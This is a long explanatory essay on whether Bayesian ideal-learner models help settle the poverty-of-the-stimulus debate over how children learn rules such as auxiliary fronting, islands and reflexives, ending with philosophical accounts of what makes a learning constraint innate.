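# Ideal learners and the poverty of the stimulus: whether rational models of induction are good idealisations of how children learn language

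## The question, and the ideas it rests on

In auxiliary fronting, English speakers turn a statement into a yes/no question by moving the auxiliary verb (a word such as "is", "can" or "will") to the front, so "The man is happy" becomes "Is the man happy?" Since Noam Chomsky's work in the 1960s, linguists and psychologists have used it as a standard example in the dispute over how much of their language children learn from the speech around them and how much they owe to a disposition they are born with.

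The difficulty appears when a statement has two auxiliaries. From "The man who is tall is happy", adult speakers form "Is the man who is tall happy?" and not "\*Is the man who tall is happy?" (the asterisk marks a sentence that the language does not allow). A child who had heard only simple questions could easily form the wrong one, because two different rules fit simple questions equally well. A linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the statement to the front, while a structural rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. "The man is happy" has only one auxiliary, so both rules move the same word, and hearing more questions of this kind would not help the child choose between them. The rules give different results only when the subject itself contains an auxiliary, as "the man who is tall" does. The correct rule refers to phrases and not to the order of words, a property linguists call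 structure dependence.

Children rarely hear sentences that could show them that the rule is structural. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier count in which such sentences made up less than 0.1% of those adults address to children. They made up about 0.2% of the paper's own collection of texts, which mixes speech to children with film subtitles and simple books. Children still settle on the structural rule by about age five.

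What must a child already have, before hearing any language, to learn the right rule? Proponents of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument hold that it must be something specific to language, because the speech children hear contains too little evidence for them to learn the rule without it. One way to find out what a body of evidence can teach is to work out what a perfect reasoner, who forgets nothing and has unlimited time, would conclude from it. No child reasons like this, and it is far from obvious that the method can tell us what children need.

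### Hypotheses and evidence

A learner's *hypothesis space* is the set of grammars or rules it can consider. For auxiliary fronting, the smallest interesting space has two members, the linear rule and the structural one. A learner whose space contained no linear rules would have nothing to find out, which is one way of picturing what an inborn constraint might do. The *prior* is the probability the learner gives each hypothesis before seeing the evidence. The *likelihood* is the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true.

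Positive evidence consists of sentences the learner hears, which show what the language allows. Negative evidence is information that a sentence is not allowed. It can be direct, as when a parent corrects a child, or indirect, as when a form the learner should have heard by now never occurs. If a child believes that English allows both versions of the question about the tall man, hearing "Is the man who is tall happy?" will not change that belief. Neither will anything else adults ordinarily say, because the child's grammar already allows all of it. Correction would help, but children cannot count on getting it. That leaves indirect negative evidence, and working out how strong that evidence can be takes some arithmetic.

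### Bayes' rule and the size principle

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a learner should assign to a hypothesis *h* after seeing data *d*:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) × P(h′)

The numerator is the likelihood times the prior. The denominator is the sum of the same product over every hypothesis h′ in the space, which makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1. Perfors, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2011), in *A tutorial introduction to Bayesian models of cognitive development*, describe this as a "law of conservation of belief", because the learner has a fixed amount of belief and data only shift it from one hypothesis to another. When only two hypotheses are compared, the sum cancels out, and the odds after the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the two likelihoods.

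Suppose a learner is choosing between two languages. The small one has 1,000 sentences, all equally likely to turn up. The large one has the same 1,000 plus another 1,000, again all equally likely. The learner starts out favouring the large language by 100 to 1. It then hears ten sentences, all of which belong to the small language.

Both languages allow all ten sentences, so neither is refuted. But each sentence had a probability of 1/1,000 if the small language is the true one, and only 1/2,000 if the large one is. Each sentence therefore favours the small language by 2 to 1, and ten independent sentences favour it by 2^10, or 1,024 to 1. Multiplying by the prior odds of 1 to 100 gives 10.24 to 1, which raises the small language's probability from about 0.01 to about 0.91. The small language becomes the more probable of the two at the seventh sentence, and after twenty such sentences the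 large language would have a probability of roughly 1 in 10,000. A single sentence from the thousand that only the large language allows would rule out the small one.

Psychologists call this the size principle. Among the hypotheses that fit the data, the smaller ones gain support, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. In the example, the only evidence against the large language is what the learner has not heard. If the large language were the true one, about half of the ten sentences should have come from the additional thousand, but none did. Perfors and colleagues offer this kind of inference as a natural solution to the problem of learning without correction.

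The absence of certain forms is stronger evidence against them the more often they should have occurred. Suppose the additional sentences would make up only one in a thousand utterances of the large language, while the shared ones keep their proportions. Each shared sentence then favours the small language by only 1 to 0.999, and it takes about 6,900 of them, instead of ten, to reach the same 1,024 to 1.

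Because the principle favours smaller languages, it also has the awkward consequence that the best hypothesis is a language containing only the ten sentences heard. If those sentences were all different, its likelihood is 10^20 times that of the small language. A learner can avoid this conclusion only if the prior counts against such a language or the hypothesis space excludes it. Bayesian models usually use a prior that favours simple hypotheses, so a grammar that merely lists sentences becomes less probable as the list gets longer. The modeller must therefore still decide what the learner brings to the task, and must state it explicitly. Including a prior in a model does not imply that it is inborn, since the learner may have acquired it from earlier experience.

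There is some evidence that young children generalise in this way, at least with words. In an experiment by Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum, which Perfors and colleagues describe, adults and three- and four-year-olds saw either one or three examples of a "fep" and then picked out the other feps from a set of 45 animals, vegetables and vehicles. After one example, their choices spread by degrees from the narrowest category to broader ones. After three, they mostly kept to the narrowest category that fitted, so if they had seen three Labradors, they mostly took "fep" to mean Labrador. Three Labradors in a row would be a suspicious coincidence if the word covered all dogs. When people think another learner picked the pictures just to ask about them, the coincidence is no longer suspicious and their inferences change.

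The arithmetic depends on an assumption about how the examples reached the learner. Navarro, Dry and Lee describe two extremes in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*. Under strong sampling, the examples are drawn from the true hypothesis, as in the case of the two languages. Under weak sampling, they are generated independently of the true hypothesis, and the learner only finds out that they belong to it. Every hypothesis that fits the data then has the same likelihood, so the size principle no longer applies, and the odds stay at 100 to 1 whether the learner hears ten sentences or ten thousand.

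Their own model lets a learner treat some fraction of its observations as strongly sampled and the rest as weakly sampled. With a fraction of one half, and 2,000 possible sentences in all, each sentence in the example favours the small language by 1.5 to 1. Ten of them favour it by about 58 to 1, which raises its probability to only 0.37, so the learner still favours the large language. In two experiments, Navarro and colleagues found that most people behaved as if they assumed some mixture of strong and weak sampling, though the proportions varied a great deal between individuals. The tasks had a single dimension and were much simpler than learning grammar, but a mixture seems a reasonable guess for speech to children too. Adults draw their sentences from the language the child is trying to learn, which is strong sampling, but they also repeat themselves, and a repeated sentence is hardly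 an independent draw.

### Two levels of explanation

None of this describes what goes on in anyone's head. David Marr, who studied vision, argued in 1982 that one can explain an information-processing system at different levels. A *computational-level* explanation states what problem the system solves and why a given solution is right. An *algorithmic-level* explanation states how the system represents its inputs and outputs and what steps lead from one to the other. A further level concerns the physical machinery. Marr's example was a cash register. The theory of addition explains what it does and why that is right for prices, while the rule of adding digits from the right and carrying explains how it does it. Another machine could add the same prices in binary, using different steps.

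Bayesian accounts of learning belong to the computational level. A *rational model* explains what people learn by showing that it is the right inference from their evidence and their prior, without specifying the steps they take to reach it. A *process model* describes the steps by which a learner with limited memory and time revises its beliefs. For the two languages, the rational model is the calculation already given. A process model might describe a learner that considers one language at a time, drops it when a sentence does not fit, and keeps no record of what it has heard. If this learner starts with the large language and hears only sentences of the small one, it will never switch, because all of those sentences also fit the large language. The Bayesian calculation gives the small language a probability of 0.91 after the same ten sentences.

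An *ideal learner* draws the best conclusion its evidence allows, with no limits on time or memory. It is an idealisation, meaning that the model deliberately makes a false assumption. If an ideal learner arrives at the right grammar, we know that the data contained enough information to find it, given a certain hypothesis space and prior, but we do not yet know whether a child could extract that information.

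### How much children hear

What an ideal learner can conclude also depends on how much it hears, and estimates of how much children hear vary widely. Yang and colleagues collect three ranges for the number of words a child has heard by the age of five: 15 to 55 million, 10 to 35 million, and 6 to 60 million. The widest comes from Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*. Frank takes about 100,000 words a month for children who grow up with little speech around them and about a million a month as a soft upper bound. Over 60 months, these rates give 6 million and 60 million words.

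A newer estimate falls inside all three ranges. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, pools transcripts from 42 children and estimates that they hear an average of 1,537 words of child-directed speech an hour. At twelve waking hours a day, that is about 561,000 words a month, or roughly 34 million over five years. One standard deviation across children is a factor of 1.71 in either direction, so about two thirds of children would hear between 20 and 58 million words by age five. The projection to age five is tentative, however, because Frank assumes a constant rate only between 8 and 36 months.

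Part of the disagreement comes from how the totals are calculated. Dupoux (2016), in *Cognitive Science in the era of Artificial Intelligence*, assumes nine waking hours a day for most of the studies he compares, which would reduce the 34 million to about 25 million. He also assumes that 62 to 64% of the speech a child hears is addressed to the child, so adding overheard speech to a count of child-directed speech would raise it by more than half. But much of the variation is real. Some children hear several times as much speech as others, and those who hear the least still learn their language. Anyone who claims that the evidence is sufficient therefore has to show that about six million words are enough.

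A child at the bottom of the range hears six million words by the age of five. At the average utterance lengths Dupoux uses, about 3.5 to 4.4 words, that is some 1.5 million utterances. The child would hear about 1,500 sentences that distinguish the linear rule from the structural one if they made up 0.1% of these utterances, and about 15 if they made up one in 100,000.

The evidence from the absence of a form can be converted into listening time in the same way. If a language's extra forms should make up one utterance in a thousand, hearing 6,900 utterances without any of them gives odds of 1,024 to 1 against that language. Those utterances contain about 28,000 words, which a child hears in a little over a week at the lowest rate of 100,000 words a month. This assumes a learner that has only two languages to choose between, treats every utterance as an independent draw, and keeps an exact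 count of them all.

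## The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, premise by premise

Chomsky noted the structure dependence of auxiliary fronting in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) and returned to it in many later works. He named the argument in *Rules and Representations* (1980), where he described it as a variant of a classical argument in the theory of knowledge. He did not define the phrase, and linguists, psychologists and philosophers used it for different things. In *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, Pullum and Scholz (2002) list thirteen claims that writers have mixed together under this name. Seven are about what children achieve, for instance that they learn quickly and always succeed, and the other six are about what children hear, for instance that it is finite and full of slips of the tongue.

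Most of the debate fits a four-premise version of the argument, where G is whatever generalisation children are supposed to have learned, such as the structural rule for questions.

1. Children end up with G.
2. What they hear is also compatible with rivals to G.
3. They reach G reliably and early.
4. No learner without biases specific to language would do so.
5. So children have biases specific to language.

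An *inductive bias* is anything other than the data that leads a learner to prefer one generalisation to another. Premises 1 to 3 imply that children have such a bias. If the data are consistent with several rules and all children settle on the same one, something besides the data must explain their choice. Pearl draws only this weak conclusion in *Poverty of the Stimulus Without Tears*, that children bring prior knowledge or abilities to the task, and warns that "prior" does not mean "innate". Hardly anyone disputes this conclusion. Even an ideal learner needs a prior, and the size principle is a bias too, though not one specific to language.

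Chomsky and other nativists defend the strong conclusion, that the bias is inborn and specific to language. This conclusion depends on premise 4 and on the assumption that children could not have acquired a linguistic bias from the language they had already heard. Pullum and Scholz make this assumption in their version of the argument by allowing only two ways of learning a language, from experience by general methods or with the help of inborn linguistic information. They concede that this may be a false dichotomy.

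### What children come to know

Premise 1 depends on the linguist describing the language correctly. In 1986 Peter Gordon reported that children between three and six would say "mice-eater" but not "rats-eater", as if they knew that irregular plurals can stand inside a compound word and regular ones cannot. He argued that they could hardly have learned this from examples, because a million words of English text contained only three compounds with the plurals of "mouse", "man", "tooth", "foot" or "goose", against 153 with the singulars. Pullum and Scholz reply that English has no such rule, since "chemicals-maker" and "securities-dealer" are ordinary words. They also suspect that Gordon's training, in which children had just said "rice-eater", made "mice-eater" come more easily. If they are right about English, there is no knowledge of a rule for an innate constraint to explain, though the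 children's behaviour may still need explaining.

With auxiliary fronting, everyone agrees on which questions English allows but not on how much to include in G. For Chomsky, G is a principle covering the rules of every human language. Pullum and Scholz object that no child needs to know anything about all languages, and that crediting children with such a principle assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. They therefore take G to be the English rule alone. Even then, if the questions that distinguish this rule from the linear rule are as rare as Chomsky says, some adults could have the linear rule without anyone noticing. Only an experiment that prompts people to ask such questions can exclude this.

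A child might also form the right questions without moving any words. Ambridge, Rowland and Gummery (2020) suggest in *Teaching the unlearnable* that children learn a frame such as "Is [thing] [action]ing?" from questions like "Is the bird cleaning?" and also learn a pattern such as "the [thing] who's [property]". Putting one inside the other yields "Is the crocodile who's hot eating?" A child who learns this way has no reason to adopt a rule about the first auxiliary. A nativist can answer that the child must still treat "the crocodile who's hot" as a single unit, which requires knowledge about phrases. That is true, but evidence for this knowledge is much easier to find, because children hear long noun phrases in statements as well as in questions.

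### Four kinds of evidence

Whether the input rules out every rival to G depends on what a child can use as evidence. Direct evidence is about the form in question. With indirect evidence, the child has to infer something about that form from other forms, from an adult's reaction or from what nobody says. Either type can be positive or negative, so there are four kinds of evidence.

| | Positive: shows what the language allows | Negative: shows what it does not allow |
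|---|---|---|
| **Direct** | An adult asks "Is the man who is tall happy?" | An adult tells the child that "\*Is the man who tall is happy?" is wrong |
| **Indirect** | "The man who is tall left" and "He left" suggest that a long phrase can do the work of a single word | An adult repeats the child's faulty question in its correct form, or the faulty form never turns up among many questions |

Parents offer little direct negative evidence. Studies going back to the 1960s, which Pearl summarises, found that parents seldom correct grammar explicitly and that children seem to ignore them when they do. More often, parents respond with a *recast*, an improved version of what the child has just said. In Pearl's invented example, a child says "I saw this penguin did what" and the adult answers "Right, you saw what this penguin did." The child learns something about grammar from this only by noticing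 that the adult has replaced the sentence rather than just continued the conversation. Pearl therefore thinks that recasts too may help only a little.

None of this matters much for auxiliary fronting. Adults can only correct or recast what children actually say, so if children never ask "\*Is the man who tall is happy?", their parents never get the chance to correct it.

### Counting the decisive questions

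Chomsky claimed in 1980 that a person might go through much or all of life without meeting a sentence that separates the structural rule from the linear one. Pullum and Scholz searched for such sentences, starting with the *Wall Street Journal* on the assumption that different kinds of text contain broadly similar constructions. The fifteenth question they collected was one, as were about 1% of the first 500. They found three more in a single recording of adults talking to Nina, a girl just over two, including "Where's the other dolly that was in here?"

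The statement behind that question is roughly "The other dolly that was in here is there". The linear rule would move "was" to the front, but the adult moved "is", so the question counts as evidence against that rule. It is also relevant to yes/no questions, provided that the child uses the same rule for both kinds of question.

Pullum and Scholz used a rate of 1% to estimate how many decisive questions a child would hear by the age of three. They started with 10 million words, the lowest of three estimates for American families. At four words per utterance, that makes 2.5 million utterances. About 30% of these, or 750,000, would be questions, and 1% of those, or 7,500, would be decisive. If the 1% rate were ten times too high, a child would still hear 750, and they challenged defenders of the argument to explain why that would not be enough.

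Legate and Yang (2002), in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, responded by counting all the decisive questions in the recordings of Nina and of a boy called Adam. The recording that Pullum and Scholz had used contained more decisive questions than any of the other 55 recordings of Nina.

| | Nina | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Adult sentences | 46,499 | 20,372 |
| Questions among them | 20,651 | 8,889 |
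| Decisive yes/no questions | 0 | 0 |
| Decisive questions with "where", "what" and the like | 14 | 4 |
| Decisive share of questions | 0.068% | 0.045% |
| Decisive share of all sentences | 0.030% | 0.020% |

To judge whether this is enough, Legate and Yang compared it with the evidence for other rules that children know by about the same age. English-speaking children stop leaving out subjects at around three. According to a common analysis, they learn this from sentences with an empty "there" as subject, such as "There is a cat", which made up 1.2% of a sample of 11,214 adult sentences. German and Dutch children learn where to place the verb at a similar age, from evidence that is also about 1.2% of what they hear. French children learn a different rule of verb placement by eighteen months, from evidence that is 7% of what they hear. Legate and Yang reason that if children learned the question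 rule from evidence, that evidence should be about as common as the evidence for other rules they know by three. For Nina, it is about forty times rarer as a share of all sentences.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because it treats every relevant sentence as equally informative, whereas a sentence that a rule forbids is much stronger evidence against the rule than one it merely makes unlikely. Legate and Yang also point out that nearly all adult English sentences contain a subject, yet children take three years to use subjects consistently. They see this as a sign of innate knowledge, but it also suggests that a form's frequency is a poor predictor of when children will learn it.

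The rival counts are closer than the percentages suggest when they are applied to the same imaginary child. At the rate found in Nina's data, a child who hears 2.5 million utterances by the age of three hears about 750 decisive questions, the same as Pullum and Scholz's fallback figure. Adam's rate gives about 490. A child who hears only 100,000 words a month would hear some 270 at Nina's rate. Legate and Yang doubt that all of these questions count, because in "What is the animal that says cockadoodledoo?" a child might take "what" to be the subject, in which case no auxiliary has moved. Without the questions they doubt, Nina's total falls from 14 to 11 and Adam's from 4 to 2.

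If only yes/no questions count, children hear almost no decisive evidence. Ambridge and colleagues (2020) report that Brian MacWhinney, who runs the CHILDES archive of recordings of children and their families, found a single decisive yes/no question in about three million utterances addressed to children. If that rate is right and such questions occur at random, a child who hears 1.5 million utterances by the age of five has a 60% chance of hearing none. A rate calculated from one example is very uncertain, but premise 2 does seem safe for yes/no questions. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether children connect "Where's the dolly that was in here?" with "Is the dolly that was in here broken?"

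Xiulin Yang and colleagues found a rate of about 0.22% in the mixed texts of POSH-Bench, their benchmark for language models. This is well above the figures from Legate and Charles Yang, probably because at most two fifths of the words in the mixed texts come from recordings of children and their families. The gap suggests that the type of text matters more than Pullum and Scholz assumed.

A question that refutes the linear rule does not establish the structural one, because other rules can also fit it. Legate and Yang mention a rule that moves the *last* auxiliary, which gives the right result for "Is the man who is tall happy?" It fails on "Is the man sure that she is coming?", where the main clause's auxiliary comes first, and children presumably hear plenty of questions like that. The linguist Robert Freidin raised the harder case of a grammar that lets speakers move any auxiliary, which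 no positive evidence can refute.

The size principle can still count against such a grammar. If the permissive grammar makes both versions of the question about the tall man equally likely, each correct version favours the structural rule by 2 to 1, the same ratio as in the example of the two languages. An ideal learner that has heard several hundred decisive questions would therefore strongly favour the structural rule over Freidin's rival. But if only yes/no questions count as evidence, the same learner may have none.

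### How early children get it right

The main evidence for premise 3 comes from Crain and Nakayama (1987), in *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation*. They asked thirty children, aged from three years and two months to five years and eleven months, to put questions to a Jabba the Hutt doll. One experimenter gave prompts such as "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy." The other worked the doll, which looked at a picture and answered yes or no. After three simpler practice sentences, each child received six with a relative clause inside the subject. A child using the linear rule should have asked "\*Is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy?"

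None of the children made that mistake, Legate and Yang report, though they did make others, such as using the auxiliary twice ("\*Is the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy?"). Crain and Nakayama concluded that children never consider rules that ignore structure. Children who say things like "Who deaded my kitty cat?" do so from about three until at least seven, so if any had adopted the linear rule, it should have shown up in their speech for years. The comparison also has a less welcome implication for nativists, which is that children must have some way of giving up a generalisation that is too broad, since they eventually stop saying "deaded", apparently without much help from correction.

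Several objections concern what the experiment could detect. In five of the six test sentences both auxiliaries were "is", so when a child used "is" twice, it was impossible to tell from the question alone which one the child had copied to the front. Crain and Nakayama investigated these errors in a second experiment and stood by their conclusion. The prompt also contained the phrase "the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse", so a child could do quite well by saying "is" and then repeating that phrase.

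The psychologist Steven Pinker suggested to Crain and Nakayama that children might avoid taking words out of clauses that give background information. In "The boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy", the relative clause tells the listener which boy is meant, so a child following this principle would not take "is" from that clause and would ask the correct question. Crain and Nakayama admitted they could not rule this out. They proposed testing it with sentences such as "Every boy who is tall is taught to play basketball", where the clause does not pick out a boy already under discussion, and guessed that children would get those right too.

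Ambridge, Rowland and Pine (2008), in *Is structure dependence an innate constraint?*, point out that simple neural networks also avoid the linear error, relying only on patterns in the words they receive. Children can also avoid this error without having mastered the construction. In an experiment from the same paper, six- and seven-year-olds still got only about 65% of such questions right. Crain and Nakayama's youngest participants had also been listening to English for more than three years, long enough to have heard hundreds of decisive questions if those with "where" and "what" count. Children do seem to avoid the linear error from an early age, but Crain and Nakayama's experiment cannot show that they did so before they had any evidence against it.

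### Islands, reflexives and "wanna"

Auxiliary fronting is the most famous case, but some others are harder to explain by learning from experience. A question with "who" or "what" leaves a gap where the answer would go. In "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" the gap follows "trust". But speakers cannot put the gap anywhere they like. Nobody turns "He trusted Jack after seeing Mary" into "\*Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" Linguists call the parts of a sentence that cannot contain the gap *islands*, such as relative clauses and clauses beginning with "after" or "whether". Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which children as young as three respect some of these restrictions.

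Islands are harder to learn than auxiliary fronting because no question an adult asks could refute the idea that gaps can go anywhere. The learner has to notice that certain questions are missing. But people would seldom ask questions with a gap inside an "after" clause even if English allowed them, so the absence of such questions is weak evidence that English forbids them.

Pullum and Scholz set such cases aside as an absence of stimulus rather than a poverty of it. Their sketch of an answer is that children may learn constructions piece by piece from the examples they hear, and never form the sweeping generalisation that would need restricting. This account must then explain why children generalise as far as they do where English permits it.

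Reflexives are words such as "himself" and "herself". In "The boy said the man likes himself", "himself" refers to the man, because a reflexive must refer to something in its own clause. In "The boy's father likes himself", "himself" cannot mean the boy, because "the boy" is inside a larger phrase, "the boy's father". These rules are part of what linguists call *binding* theory. A child might instead suppose that "himself" can mean any male person mentioned earlier. Only sentences with more than one candidate can provide evidence against this, and Yang and colleagues put their rate at about 0.067%, less than a third of their figure for decisive questions. Children come close to adult accuracy by about six, and earlier in some studies.

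This evidence is rarer and harder to interpret than a question about a tall man. Word order in the question shows which auxiliary the speaker has moved, but nothing in a sentence with "himself" shows whom the word refers to, so the child has to work that out from the situation. Reflexives still give the learner more evidence than islands do. If "himself" could refer to either person, speakers should sometimes use it to mean the boy, so each time they clearly mean the man is evidence that it cannot refer to the boy.

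English speakers can contract "want to" to "wanna" in "Who do you want to kiss?" but not in "Who do you want to laugh?" The usual explanation is that "who" is the subject of "laugh", so it leaves a gap between "want" and "to" that blocks the contraction. Yang and colleagues put the amount of direct positive evidence for this restriction at zero, yet children judge such sentences as adults do by about three years and eleven months.

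Here, as with islands, the child has to learn that something is impossible. Contraction is optional, so a speaker who says "Who do you want to laugh?" might also have been free to say "wanna". But "wanna" could have appeared in each such question and did not, so a child can notice its absence more easily than the absence of a question nobody had reason to ask. A child who learned "wanna" piece by piece, as a verb for what people want to do themselves, would not be tempted to overuse it. Yang and colleagues, however, also cite studies in which children kept making the error in their own speech after they had begun to reject it in other people's, so at least some children do generalise too far.

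### From some bias to a linguistic one

Premise 4 is a claim about every possible learner that lacks linguistic biases, so counting sentences cannot establish it. In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved a theorem that many readers have taken to show that nobody could learn a language from experience alone. Pullum and Scholz reject this interpretation as a gross overstatement. Legate and Yang look for support in the order in which children learn things. For example, children learning English master the use of subjects late, while children learning French master the placement of verbs early. A learner that merely reproduced the frequencies in adult speech would not behave like this. But a learner with a preference for simple rules, or with a poor memory, would not reproduce those frequencies either, and neither trait is specific to language.

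A single learner that succeeded on what children hear, without any linguistic bias, would refute the premise. Ambridge, Rowland and Gummery had hoped to show that children can build complex questions out of simpler pieces. In recordings of speech to twelve children aged two and three, they found about 1,300 questions like "Is the bird cleaning?" but only 17 noun phrases of the exact form of "the one that's lying down", though there would be many more if children recognise the similarity to phrases such as "the one that you like". They then trained 122 children between four and six. All practised simple questions. Half also practised phrases like "the bird who's sad", and the other half phrases like "the sad bird". After five sessions the two groups were equally good at complex questions overall, although the children who had practised phrases like "the bird who's sad" doubled the auxiliary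 less often and did better on the first attempt. Many of the children evidently knew the construction already, so we can infer little from the experiment about how they had learned it.

Fitz and Chang (2017) trained a neural network to turn structured representations of meaning into sentences. It learned to produce complex yes/no questions without any examples of them, and made errors such as auxiliary doubling about as often as children do. If people's thoughts have this kind of structure, whatever language they speak, then the bias that helps them learn is not linguistic. A nativist could object that the modellers divided up the meanings in a way that suits English grammar, and so gave the model part of what it was supposed to learn.

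Innate grammar might not solve the problem either. Ambridge, Pine and Lieven (2014), in *Child language acquisition*, argue that inborn grammatical principles would not help children with structure dependence, islands or reflexives. Even if they are right, that leaves open how children learn these things. Pullum and Scholz expected the search for a sound example of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument to undermine itself. To find out what learners without linguistic biases cannot do, researchers have to build and test such learners, and each success removes a case that had seemed to require innate knowledge.

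## What it means for a constraint on learning to be innate

In 1954 the philosopher Nelson Goodman made up the colour word "grue". It applies to things that someone examines before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Suppose the date is the start of the year 3000. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. People expect emeralds first dug up in 3001 to be green, although "all emeralds are grue" fits everything they have seen just as well. As Gross and Rey point out in *Innateness*, one can invent such a word for every future date, so the evidence can never rule them all out.

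Both hypotheses give every observation to date the same probability, so the likelihoods cancel and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. The same problem arises in learning grammar. A child could suppose that English uses the structural rule for questions until the year 3000 and the linear rule from then on, and nothing anyone says today would be evidence against it.

Any learner that generalises must therefore prefer some hypotheses to others that fit its evidence equally well. Treating them all as equally probable is also a prior, as Perfors notes in *Bayesian Models of Cognition* (2012), and a learner that gave green and grue equal weight would not know what colour to expect in 3001. A preference for short rules would help, because the definition of "grue" includes a date and that of "green" does not, but which rules are short depends on the vocabulary in which the learner states them.

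Chomsky, who had been Goodman's student, thought that children's preference for certain grammars was a more elaborate case of the same riddle. Goodman himself drew no nativist conclusion from it. The riddle doesn't establish linguistic nativism, because it shows that people need some bias to learn about anything, not that they need a special one for language. Hardly anyone now believes that the mind starts as a blank slate, so the dispute is over which biases children have, how strong these are, and whether any of them concern only language.

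### How strong, and how specific

A *hard constraint* gives a hypothesis a prior of zero or leaves it out of the hypothesis space, which has the same effect. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there whatever the learner hears. A *soft constraint* only gives the hypothesis a low prior. Suppose a learner starts with odds of a million to one against the linear rule but grows up among people who use it, and each sentence it hears favours that rule by 2 to 1. The odds are about even after 20 sentences and about 1,000 to 1 in the rule's favour after 30.

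These two learners would behave alike among English speakers, because neither would hear anything that favoured the linear rule over the structural one. None of the children in Crain and Nakayama's experiment made the linear error, but we can't tell from this which kind of constraint they had, if either. To find out, researchers have to see how people respond to a language that breaks the constraint, and for practical reasons they use small invented languages.

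In *Empiricism, syntax, and ontogeny*, Dupre (2021) analyses Culbertson and Smolensky's (2012) Bayesian model of learning word order. The learner hears nouns with either an adjective or a numeral, and estimates how often each comes before the noun. English puts both first ("green cars", "two cars"), while Spanish mostly puts adjectives after the noun and numerals before it. The model's prior combines a regularising bias, which pulls both estimates towards "always" or "never", with a set of weights that favours some combinations of word orders over others.

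The prior that best predicted the data regularised strongly and favoured the two patterns in which adjectives and numerals are on the same side of the noun. It gave the Spanish pattern a low weight and the reverse pattern ("green cars" but "cars two") a weight of zero. Real languages show a similar asymmetry. Those that put adjectives first usually put numerals first too, but many that put numerals first put adjectives last.

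Even this zero is not quite a hard constraint. No part of the prior favours the rare pattern, but the parts that favour the other patterns still give a little probability to every combination, so the learner would acquire the rare pattern with enough examples. Chomsky's claim about rules that ignore structure is stronger, since he holds that children never consider them.

The two parts of the prior also differ in scope. If 80% of the adjectives a learner hears come before the noun, a learner with a flat prior expects 80% in future, whereas a regularising learner expects more. Dupre thinks this regularising bias is probably not specific to language, because learners of all kinds have to filter out noise, but sees no way to derive a preference for certain word orders from anything outside language. The second claim may concede too much to the nativist. "Put modifiers first" is one rule, while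 separate rules for adjectives and numerals are two, so a general preference for fewer rules would favour the patterns that put both on the same side of the noun. It would not explain why the learner treats the two mixed patterns differently.

Similar doubts arise over the examples in the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. In the encyclopedia entry *Innateness and Language*, Dupre allows that structure dependence might have counterparts outside language, but finds it harder to see any for island constraints. If that is right, island constraints are a better case for a specifically linguistic bias than structure dependence is.

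### Two machines and four definitions

None of this settles what makes a bias innate. Innate can't mean "present at birth", because some innate traits, such as beards and breasts, develop later. Defining it as "in the genes" also fails, because every trait needs both genes and an environment, and there is no general way to say how much each contributes.

Dupre imagines two machines that respond to strings of letters. Machine E looks for a pattern in its input and reproduces it. Machine R takes the first letter and repeats it.

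| Input | Output of E | Output of R |
|---|---|---|
| aaaaaa… | aaaaaa… | aaaaaa… |
| ababab… | ababab… | aaaaaa… |
| all the king's horses | nonsense, or nothing | aaaaaa… |

The input causes the output in both machines, but only E's output resembles its input for a reason. Someone could reconstruct most of the input from E's output, but could learn only its first letter from R's. R can produce 26 different outputs, while E can produce as many as there are patterns it can detect. Dupre designed the machines to illustrate his own definition of innateness, so a definition that fails to distinguish them is not necessarily wrong, but they make it easy to see what each definition counts as innate.

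*Canalisation* is the biologist C. H. Waddington's term for development that reaches the same result despite differences in the environment. Ariew (1996), in *Innateness and Canalization*, proposes that a trait is innate to the degree that its development is canalised. In the standard example, the animal behaviour researcher Konrad Lorenz found that female mallards raised only among pintail ducks ignore pintail males but begin their own species' courtship behaviour as soon as they see a male mallard. By this measure, learning some language or other is very innate, but learning French is not, because it requires quite specific surroundings.

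In a world where strings begin with many different letters, machine R's output varies from one place to the next, so it is poorly canalised, even though R produces the repetition entirely by itself. Machine E copies everything, but in a world that contains only the letter "a" it always produces the same output and is therefore highly canalised. The belief that one has a nose raises the same problem, because everyone acquires it in any ordinary environment, but presumably by noticing the nose. Ariew later answered that one should also consider environments without the relevant experience, but as Gross and Rey observe, this requires already knowing which experiences are relevant.

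Given enough ordinary English, an ideal learner reaches the same grammar from any sample, which seriously weakens uniform success as a test of innateness. The fact that all children arrive at the structural rule therefore does little to show that they didn't learn it.

The philosophers Fiona Cowie and Richard Samuels look instead at how a trait comes about. They define a psychological trait as innate if psychology has to assume it and leave biology or some other science to explain how people acquire it. This definition fits the way psychologists argue, but it counts too many traits as innate. An iron rod went through the head of Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker, and changed his personality. Psychology does not explain that change, but nobody would call it innate. Samuels therefore adds that the trait must arise in the normal course of development. Gross and Rey doubt that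 science can supply the required sense of "normal". A rare environment need not be abnormal, and brain surgery might help someone to have more children. The two machines both register letters and apply a rule to them, so if this counts as a psychological process, neither output is innate.

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, instead distinguished *rational* from *brute-causal* acquisition. In rational acquisition, experience gives the learner evidence for what it comes to believe or represent. In brute-causal acquisition, experience merely triggers a change, as a blow to the head might. This separates E from R, but it leaves Fodor to explain why people get the concept of a doorknob from doorknobs and not from giraffes, if they do not acquire it by weighing evidence. Louise Antony suggests adding a third category, "intelligible-causal", in *Not Rational, But Not Brutely Causal Either* (2020).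 Dupre also objects that a thing can take on the structure of its surroundings without any reasoning. A dented bumper, for instance, may have roughly the shape of whatever hit it.

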